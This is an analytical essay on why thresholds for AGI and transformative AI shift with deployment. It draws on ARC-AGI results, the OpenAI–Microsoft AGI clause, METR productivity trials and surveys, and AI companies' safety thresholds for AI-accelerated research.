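People may go on paying for human work that AI could do as well. Restrepo doubts that this will matter much. He asks whether someone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI performed as well as the best therapists, was always available and never got tired. He thinks enough computing power could make up for a missing "human touch", though it might cost too much to be worthwhile. Other work, such as live performance, may stay human because audiences want to watch a person. By his classification, much of this is supplementary work, which can stay human without holding back growth.

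A transformation may still be possible while people do much of the work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that even if regulation or a taste for human-made goods protected much of the economy, automating the rest could produce very large temporary gains, at least fourfold in its worked example. At the pace in Cotra's definition, with output doubling every two and a half years, a fourfold gain would take five years and a tenfold gain just over eight. If a burst like that counts as TAI, some protected work won't prevent it. A definition that requires fast growth to continue indefinitely is much harder to meet, because the protected work eventually limits the growth rate.

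Laws are harder to get around than preferences, because a hospital can't ignore a licensing rule the way a customer can change their mind about a therapist. In Restrepo's model, reserving a task for people has the same effect as making the compute it requires infinite, so his first assumption fails even if the AI could do the task perfectly. The effect on growth depends on the task. If judges must be human, he would expect little effect, since he lists judicial work as possibly supplementary. If the law required a person to approve every experiment or every change to the power grid, growth would depend on how many people were available to approve them.

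A country that kept such a rule would have a reason to drop it once a rival grew faster without it, which limits how long a rule that slows growth is likely to last. But no AI, however capable, can satisfy a requirement that a person make the decision, so if the rule covers a real bottleneck, T(w) has no finite value until legislators change the law.

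## Changing benchmarks and definitions of AGI

The arguments for a lower or a higher threshold start from a specific effect, such as a tenfold gain in output. Public debate is mostly about AGI, whose tests and definitions keep changing. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI with puzzles, has replaced its main test twice. OpenAI and Microsoft spent years revising the AGI terms of their contract and then apparently dropped them. In September 2026 OpenAI's president announced an "AGI era", and several experts disagreed. Some people conclude from this that there is no threshold to reach.

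### A cloud without an edge

Ord's version of that view, in his essay for Forethought, still allows that the term AGI has been useful. He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers walk into. They can't say exactly when they entered it, but the word "cloud" still helped them prepare. They roped themselves together because they expected poor visibility, and they packed cameras for the view from above the cloud, which stands for superintelligence. Ord thinks vague concepts help most from a distance and least near the boundary, where he believes AI is now. He still forecasts transformative AI, which he takes to be the point at which AI changes civilization dramatically, because that change is likely to disrupt any plan that hasn't produced results by then.

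A cloud has no sharp edge, but a hiker can define one as the point where visibility falls below 50 meters. That point has a particular height on any given day, and it is lower on damp days. Similarly, once a forecaster chooses a definite effect, T(w) has a particular value for each w. Deployment could therefore change the capability needed for that effect even if AGI has no sharp boundary.

Others go further and describe TAI as a process whose start and finish people will recognize only in hindsight. They would count it as a transformation if AI raised productivity growth from 2% to 4% a year for a decade, and they don't think this would require very advanced AI. Productivity would end up 21% higher than with 2% growth. In Cotra's version, the economy would double every two and a half years, making output sixteen times as large after a decade as at the start. People who think the transformation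 has already begun mostly define it by a much smaller effect, which weaker AI can produce.

A deeper reason to doubt that AI will cross a single line is that "human level" may not be a single level. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday that she dislikes the term AGI because it assumes people have general intelligence, whereas she thinks human intelligence is specific to the environments people live in. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser's article for Scientific American, draws on interviews with researchers who disagree by years about when AGI arrived or will arrive, though they disagree little about what the models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate,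 so he thinks AGI came with them. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, wants a system that learns much more from much less data, and by that standard AGI isn't here.

### How wording changes a survey's answer

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two dates ought to be almost the same, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers answered both questions in the same year, so no change in the world can explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps the question about labor made them think about employers, customers and laws as well as what machines can do.

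Counting from 2023, the expected wait was 24 years under one wording of the question and 93 years, nearly four times as long, under the other. Ord notes that forecasts under the first wording had shortened by about 30% since the previous year's survey, and that ChatGPT came out during that year.

Individual forecasters' dates are also hard to compare when they are forecasting different events. Ord cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose median date is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as quickly as a person in any white-collar work. He also cites Ege Erdil, whose median is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The 13-year gap may partly reflect different views of AI progress and partly the difference between AI being able to learn a job and having taken it over. In 2023, Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo avoided this problem by all forecasting when AI would be able to replace 99% of "current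 fully remote jobs". Their medians were still far apart because they had different beliefs about AI.

### Corrected tests, raised standards and a changed world

People once treated chess as a test of general intelligence. They rightly stopped after programs that could do nothing else beat the best players, which showed that chess was a weak proxy. Musser describes a long history of such revisions, in which the field redrew the boundary to keep machines and people apart after each advance, first in chess, then Go, then chatbots. Some of these revisions were corrections, and others probably raised the standard because a machine had met it. Neither kind changes how capable an AI has to be to transform the world.

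Whether a system counts as AGI can also change under a fixed definition, because changes in the world can alter what the definition's words refer to. Only this kind of change makes a threshold path-dependent.

We can tell these cases apart by comparing how the same AI does under the same wording in a world that deployed earlier AI and in one that didn't. If the AI passes in one world and fails in the other, the standard depends on the path. If the verdict changes only after someone rewrites the standard, the standard doesn't depend on the path. The rewrite corrects a proxy if the AI that passed the old version lacks the ability people were trying to measure. If the AI has that ability and people now want something more, they have raised the standard.

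### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems its makers neither designed nor trained it for. To measure this he wrote a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Each puzzle gives a few examples, typically three, of one colored grid turning into another. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for a particular one. The rules need only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects and small numbers. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%.

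In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with more complex puzzles in the same format, each solved by at least two members of the public. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% with extra software that made it check and refine its answers. By then ARC Prize had reason to distrust the format, because another Gemini model had referred to the number 3 as green while solving a puzzle. The puzzles do use green for 3, but ARC Prize had given the model only grids of numbers and hadn't mentioned the puzzles or any colors. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training, and the private puzzles were similar enough to the public ones for this to help. Chollet and colleagues couldn't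 tell how much it helped or whether any developer had intended it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at launch. Later models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* puts GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

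In September, six months after ARC-AGI-3 came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, which make the effect of the setup clearer.

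| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% score and says that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize now reports both scores, though it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different developers, while the higher one better reflects what a customer gets. The gap shows that a model's capability depends partly on the software around it. Developers probably learn how to build that software from earlier products, so if they had never deployed AI agents, they might have had the same model and got less out of it.

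With the memory features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. It called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", since the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Under Chollet's rule, which has been in place since 2024, each test is one attempt to find something easy for people and hard for AI. A new test therefore doesn't raise the standard for AGI as long as ordinary people find it easy. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But it is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Very few people could do either, so these tests would raise the standard unless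 ARC Prize finds versions that ordinary people can manage.

Chollet's rule could also become path-dependent, because it compares AI with people as they are. If people lost skills by relying on AI, they would find fewer tasks easy, and AI would satisfy the rule sooner. This would probably have little effect on the puzzles, because they rely on knowledge that four-year-olds have.

### AGI as a contract term

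OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to define AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording to OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI" technologies to the company, so AGI marked the limit of what Microsoft was buying. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and OpenAI's board could restrict its access to future technology by declaring AGI (Fortune, 2025).

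The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract of this size. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition and the process unchanged. Two months later, new terms made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and gave Microsoft a license to OpenAI's models through 2032. Willison and The Verge both interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause.

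None of these changes happened because an AI had met the old standard. The companies wanted terms they could apply, and the panel changed who would decide more than what would be decided. So this history isn't evidence that the threshold moved.

The profit test, however, is path-dependent even if its wording stays the same. What a model can earn depends on how many customers are ready to use it and how many rivals sell something as good. If earlier AI had taught thousands of companies to build their work around such models, a new model might earn $100 billion, while the same model might earn a tenth of that if companies were unprepared. But if earlier profits had also attracted ten strong competitors, prices might fall close to cost, and even a far better model might never pass. A lawyer could check OpenAI's profits in its accounts, whereas nobody could check "most economically valuable work"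 in the same way, but those profits reflect the company's market position as much as its technology.

Definitions that carry penalties also affect what people are willing to measure. According to Fortune, Wired reported that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI later.

### The declarations of 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has declared twice in 2026 that AGI exists. In March he said "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Fortune*). According to TechSpot (2026), he was pointing to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On September 6 he wrote "AGI has arrived", this time because of Astra.

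Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had started this second round three days earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him saying he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though users could decide for themselves. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Since the clause had apparently ended in April, his opinion no longer threatened Microsoft's rights.

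Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been moving away from the term AGI since at least August 2025. Shortly before the launch he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Altman thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would not matter. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that it was a marketing term but suspected that OpenAI still needed to "achieve" it to raise money. He also expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Under Chollet's rule, one such task would show that AGI isn't here.

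Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had made a related argument with Quattrociocchi and Capraro before Astra came out. Their *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* objected that claims that AGI has arrived mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world, which they regard as the traditional meaning of general intelligence. ARC Prize's experience with Gemini supports this complaint about weak proxies.

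Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics like Marcus of raising the standard for AGI. In August 2025 it described a first stage of AGI, in which software can build tools, learn new skills and collaborate, and it judges that Astra only just qualifies. It points out that Marcus helped write a 2025 definition of AGI but now uses ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. To show that he raised the standard, Forrester would have to show that Astra meets the 2025 definition, but it doesn't score Astra against that definition. Forrester's own criteria have the advantage of predating Astra's release by 13 months, but they are much easier to meet, since Forrester says the first stage covers an AI that works in one domain under close supervision.

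All of these people were judging the same model in the same month, and their verdicts differ because their definitions do. None of this is evidence that deployment has changed anything. It would help if they at least checked the definition OpenAI published. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which might have shown how close Astra comes to the charter's standard. Investors seem not to have cared much either way, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

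The AGI label may also matter less for transformation than either side assumes. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. He counts that against calling it AGI. But if a similar system made every scientist ten times faster, it might well be transformative.

### When deployment changes which work is valuable

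The standard set by the charter's definition can change even if its wording stays the same. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labor markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI affects all of these.

Suppose office work accounts for 60% of what people spend on work and in-person work for the other 40%. An AI outperforms people at all the office work and none of the in-person work. On the day of its release it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so by the charter it is AGI. Firms then deploy it, and office work becomes cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5, the share of spending that goes to office work is

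share = 0.6√p / (0.6√p + 0.4)

where p is the new price of office work divided by the old one.

| Price of office work, compared with before | Share of spending | Does the AI outperform people at most valuable work? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | Yes |
| 44% | 50% | Borderline |
| 10% | 32% | No |
| 1% | 13% | No |

Once the price has fallen by more than 56%, the AI no longer qualifies, even though its abilities have not changed. It would still qualify if nobody had deployed it. Where it has been deployed, an AI would also have to do some in-person work to qualify, so the threshold is higher.

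If buyers respond to lower prices by buying much more office work, the threshold falls instead. With an elasticity of 2, an AI that outperforms people at only 40% of the work, by value, would qualify once its price fell by a third, even if it did not improve. The first case seems more typical of whole economies, since the share of income spent on computers has fallen as they have become better and cheaper. Demand for a particular kind of work, such as programming, could still grow fast enough to reverse the effect.

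All this assumes that spending is the right measure of value, but the charter doesn't specify a measure. One could instead measure how much the economy would lose if the work stopped. Office work would then remain extremely valuable however cheap it became, much as water does, and the AI would still count as AGI. OpenAI could also avoid the problem by counting only the work that was valuable at a fixed date, such as 2018, when it published the charter. Karnofsky and Davidson both fixed dates for their own lists of work, so the lists leave out jobs that didn't exist yet.

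OpenAI's safety rules contain a standard with a similar property. Axios reports that Astra is the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that Astra could reach this level. Whether a model meets the standard depends on how well systems are protected. If companies had already used weaker models to find and fix most of their flaws, Astra might not have qualified. If they had instead used weaker models to write a lot of careless code, an earlier model might have qualified.

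### A definition with fixed weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, avoids most of this. It compares AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including acquired knowledge and long-term memory storage, each weighted 10% and drawn from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with memory storage among the most serious gaps.

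Deploying AI can't change these weights. If AI made office work nearly free, each ability would still count for 10%, and GPT-5 would still score 57%. Google DeepMind's definition is less stable. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that DeepMind compares AI with skilled people and calls an AI "competent" when it beats half of them and "expert" when it beats 90%. As of DeepMind's 2025 update, AI had reached only "emerging", the level below "competent". If AI drove the weaker half of a profession into other work, the remaining members would be better on average, and AI would need to be more capable to earn the same label.

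The abilities of a well-educated adult could also change if schools taught less because students relied on AI, or more because AI was a good tutor. Defining AGI by comparison with well-educated adults in a specific year would avoid this problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues give up any link between an AI's score and its effects. Because they weight abilities equally, an AI that met the standard in everything except storing long-term memories would score 90%. An employer might find it nearly useless for a job that takes months to learn, while a research laboratory that kept good written records might find it extremely useful. The AI would be equally far from AGI in both places, but it might be transformative in a world with many such laboratories.

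## Measuring AI's contribution when few will work without it

A fixed baseline, such as Karnofsky's list of the work people did in 2016, keeps a definition from changing over time, but researchers still have to find out what people could do at that date without AI. In early 2025 researchers could ask programmers to work without their AI tools for a few hours, but by early 2026 many programmers were refusing.

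### METR's two trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. In it, 16 developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they already knew well, and could use AI on a randomly chosen half of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The AI lacked some of the developers' knowledge of their projects, and they spent a lot of time cleaning up its code. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it shows little about what AI does for programmers now, but its participants did agree to do half their tasks without AI.

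In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI making no difference.

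METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

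A few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take ten hours each, on which AI saves 5%, and three that take 20 hours each, which AI cuts to two. AI reduces the total from 130 hours to 72.5, a speedup of 1.8x. If the developer holds back the three long tasks, the measured speedup is only 1.05x. METR believes the bias is limited because most developers and tasks were unaffected, but in this example the developer holds back only three of the ten tasks.

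The remaining tasks had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some had started choosing different work because AI was good at it.

Even a trial with no missing tasks would measure the wrong baseline if programmers have lost some of their skill at working without AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. A trial in 2026 would measure H(w), what programmers can do unaided now, while the formal definition of an Automated Coder uses H(w₀), what they could do unaided when the definition was written. Lost skills would make AI look more useful, withheld tasks make it look less useful, and a trial like METR's can't separate the two effects.

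### Asking people instead

Surveys avoid having to persuade people to work without AI, because respondents only have to imagine it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

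The March 2025 figure falls within the period when METR's first trial found a slowdown. Both results could be right because the groups were different, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The developers in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know about this finding, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could check two of them against their published work, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

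Selection is a problem in this survey too, though it probably biases the results in the opposite direction from selection in the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff matter more for forecasts because they come from inside a leading AI company. The reported speedup was 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026, and the AI Futures Project uses this rise to estimate how fast uplift is growing. But the two figures aren't comparable. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's August update, the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. According to METR, the second came from a poll of 130 people on Slack, and the surveys for two models released in between had fewer than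 20 respondents each. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so surveying them in September would make the growth look too small. But a few very high answers would raise a geometric mean more than a median, which would make the growth look too large.

It is also unclear what the staff meant by 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee could work four times as many hours without it. The author would expect advanced AI much sooner if that were true. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, that AI raises the productivity of AI research labor by 1.7x.

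The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, but argues that this matters little for the growth rate unless the bias has been growing. The bias may well have grown, even if everyone answered honestly.

### Faster at which tasks?

When AI makes some work faster, people do more of it, such as building dashboards and small tools they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR's *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. The gain in value lies between the two speedups.

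Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week thinking and ten hours writing code, and

value = thinking^0.75 × code^0.25

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool for describing how inputs combine. METR used the same kind of function in July 2026 to ask how much more value researchers create when they produce eight times as much code. With the weights above, the answer is 8^0.25, or about 1.7x. The function also implies that the researcher keeps dividing the week in the same way however fast coding becomes. The results for two coding speeds are:

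| AI makes coding | Speedup on the old week's work | Gain in value | Speedup on the new week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x faster | 1.14x | 1.19x | 1.25x |
| 13x faster | 1.30x | 1.90x | 4.00x |

In the second row, the researcher still thinks for 30 hours and codes for ten, but now produces code that would have taken 130 hours by hand. That week's work would take 160 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher could truthfully report a speedup of 4x. The old week's work would take just under 31 hours with AI instead of 40, a speedup of only 1.3x.

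The weights are made up, but with these two coding speeds the last column matches Anthropic's figures of 1.25x and 4x. If the change took seven months, as it did at Anthropic, (uplift − 1) would seem to double every two months. Measured by value, it would double about every three months. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff do answer with their current tasks in mind.

Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about how tasks combine to produce value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, METR's economists agree that they simplified but say their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

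Measuring AI's contribution with a fixed list of old tasks has its own problem. In a May 2026 post, METR examined an estimate that took its tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Records of conversations with Claude suggested that AI cut the time for a task by 80%. Applied to tasks making up about 11% of the economy, that saving implies an output gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks this is too high, even though leaving out new tasks should make it too low, because people bring Claude the parts of a task where it helps most. Someone whose task is "prepare financial reports" may ask Claude only to fix a spreadsheet formula.

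### Progress without AI

The same uncertainty affects forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Model originally assumed that today's rate of progress is about what human researchers would achieve without AI, because a world without AI assistance is easier to simulate. The forecasters dropped this assumption in August because they thought AI was starting to speed up research noticeably.

The assumption made the model's forecasts of AI progress too fast. Suppose the length of coding task that AI can complete doubles four times a year. Human researchers alone would increase effective compute tenfold a year, but with AI's help it grows 16-fold. Matching the four doublings to the human-only rate implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings four doublings. Applying that ratio to the actual 16-fold growth gives a forecast of 4.8 doublings a year, which is 20% too many.

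Correcting the error requires estimating how much AI contributed over the past year, and most of the evidence for that comes from the same trials and surveys. The AI Futures Project therefore has to guess about the recent past as well as the future. In 2023, a forecaster could have treated the actual rate of progress as the human-only rate with little error.

### Safety rules that refer to the past

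AI companies face this problem in their own safety rules. Each of the three leading companies has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and reaching it triggers stricter safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of these thresholds.

| Company | Required speed of AI progress | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Twice as fast | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
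| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times as fast, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates |

Nobody can observe Anthropic's baseline, since its researchers all have AI. Anthropic's rule also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling, and judging that means estimating uplift. OpenAI can look up its 2024 progress, but a company that has since bought many more chips may be faster for that reason alone.

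OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets a lower threshold, which a model reaches if its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The effect is measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. A company can't easily reconstruct that baseline two years later, especially for researchers who have joined since.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are more similar than they look. A developer that progresses at five times the old trend for three months makes 15 months of progress, which puts it a year ahead of that trend. Progressing at twice the old trend for a year puts it equally far ahead. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum of AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

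They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index and compare each company's newest model with an earlier one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 just over four months earlier. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below five.

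The period that sets the trend has to stay fixed. Otherwise, as with economic growth, a company whose progress kept accelerating might never reach five times trend.

This kind of baseline is easier to preserve than METR's. Researchers can retest a model from 2024 if its developer has kept it, and it will perform as it did then, but they can't bring back a programmer from 2024. The scores may still shift, because Epoch AI has to replace tests that models have mastered. Better software around a model can also raise its score, so the trend might need recalculating.

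The index doesn't show how much of the speed comes from AI, though. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the company's computing power jumped at the same time, but they also argue that much faster progress calls for more caution whatever its cause. I think the second approach is better for a safety rule, because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner either way. The cause still matters for forecasting when AI will automate research.

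*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three complaints about the five-times rule.

The rule would trigger only after about three years' worth of progress had accumulated. It also doesn't define a "generational" improvement, and OpenAI alone judges whether a model has met it. The essay proposes halting instead when METR's time horizon at 50% success passes two months. METR's horizons have a fixed human baseline because METR already has skilled people's times on the tasks. But Anterola and colleagues found in May 2026 that the measure was close to its ceiling because the best models could finish all but a few of the tasks. Extending it would mean paying skilled people to work without AI on tasks that take weeks or months.

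### The tools of 2021

OpenAI's rules for biological and chemical weapons use an earlier baseline. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example date for judging whether a danger is new enough to track.

That version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate the company's new model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2021 comparison still stands, at least formally.

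An early baseline prevents a series of small gains from going unnoticed. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by 20%, none would look alarming next to its predecessor, but with the fifth, the chance would be 2.5 times what it was in 2021.

Measuring how much AI has helped since 2021 requires a control group that works as people did then, which is hard to recreate. Anterola and colleagues describe a RAND trial, published in 2024, in which some teams planned a biological attack with AI and others had only the internet. The plans were about equally viable. If researchers repeated the trial today, search engines would give the control group AI-written answers, and some participants would have learned their biology from a chatbot. The control group would therefore do better than people in 2021, and the trial would understate how much AI has helped since then.

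### Ways to recover a baseline

Higher pay would bring back some of the developers who refuse to work without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. The developers who gain most from AI, whom the last trial missed, would want more pay to work without it. METR suggests giving the question real consequences by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Such trials will become more expensive as AI improves, and higher pay can't restore skills that developers have already lost.

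Giving everyone the same task stops participants from holding back tasks where AI helps most, but someone still has to choose the task. A task typical of 2024 would show how much AI speeds up the old work and would probably understate AI's value, while one typical of 2026 would probably overstate it. Testing both kinds of task would at least give a range. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but it expects that even more people would refuse to take part.

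Records of ordinary work are easier to collect. METR took 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and had another AI estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings for the seven staff members ranged from 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these as rough upper limits. The transcripts leave out work done without AI, and someone who codes four times as fast for half the day but spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The transcripts also include work that nobody would have done by hand. In a sample of eight pieces of code, the staff said they would not have written about half of them without AI.

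The transcripts record the time people spent with AI quite well, but the time the same work would have taken without it is an AI's guess. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the guesses against, and most were lower than the AI's. Records made before people relied on AI would be better evidence. METR has published the data from its 2025 trial, which includes how long developers took on the tasks they did without AI. In principle, researchers could give future models the same tasks, starting from the same code. However, the finished code is public, so it may be in a model's training data.

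It is probably too late to collect a clean baseline for programming, but other occupations have adopted AI more slowly. Researchers could still pay accountants, lawyers and administrators to do a normal week's work without AI, and keep the tasks, times and results private. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI milestone compares AI with the people who do 95% of remote jobs, so checking it will require such records for hundreds of occupations, and they will cost more to collect every year.

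## Whether deployment outside AI companies matters

Paying accountants and lawyers to work without AI, so that researchers have a baseline, makes sense only if it matters how AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Some people who expect transformative AI soon think it hardly matters. In their view, the decisive step is automating AI research, which a few companies can do with their own staff, chips and models. Each AI researcher would then build a better one, until some system could do everyone else's work too. If they are right, years of using chatbots in hospitals and banks will not change when the first automated researcher arrives or how capable it has to be.

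### The silent route

Forethought calls this kind of loop an intelligence explosion, and calls it "silent" if AI has had little effect on the world beforehand. It argues that anyone who prepares only for AGI is either betting on something close to this route or assuming that the same preparations suit every route.

The strongest case Forethought can find for the bet combines two beliefs. The first, "rapid AGI", is that progress will be too fast or too sudden for other AI technologies to develop and spread first. The second is that people who already worry about AI could do an unusual amount of good on a silent route, because few outsiders would be working on the dangers, the stakes would be extremely high and the world would still look much as it does now. This leverage is a reason to work on the silent route even if it is unlikely, but it doesn't make the route more likely. The claim that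 outside deployment is irrelevant therefore depends on rapid AGI.

Forethought doubts that belief. Today's systems already seem close to being able to drive large changes, and technologies rarely advance in big jumps, so AI short of AGI should still be able to change a lot. Adoption can also be quick. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same article, adds that about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT launched. Smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation each went from niche to very widespread in less than a decade. Some tools can also matter with few direct users, since a forecast that journalists rely on reaches their readers.

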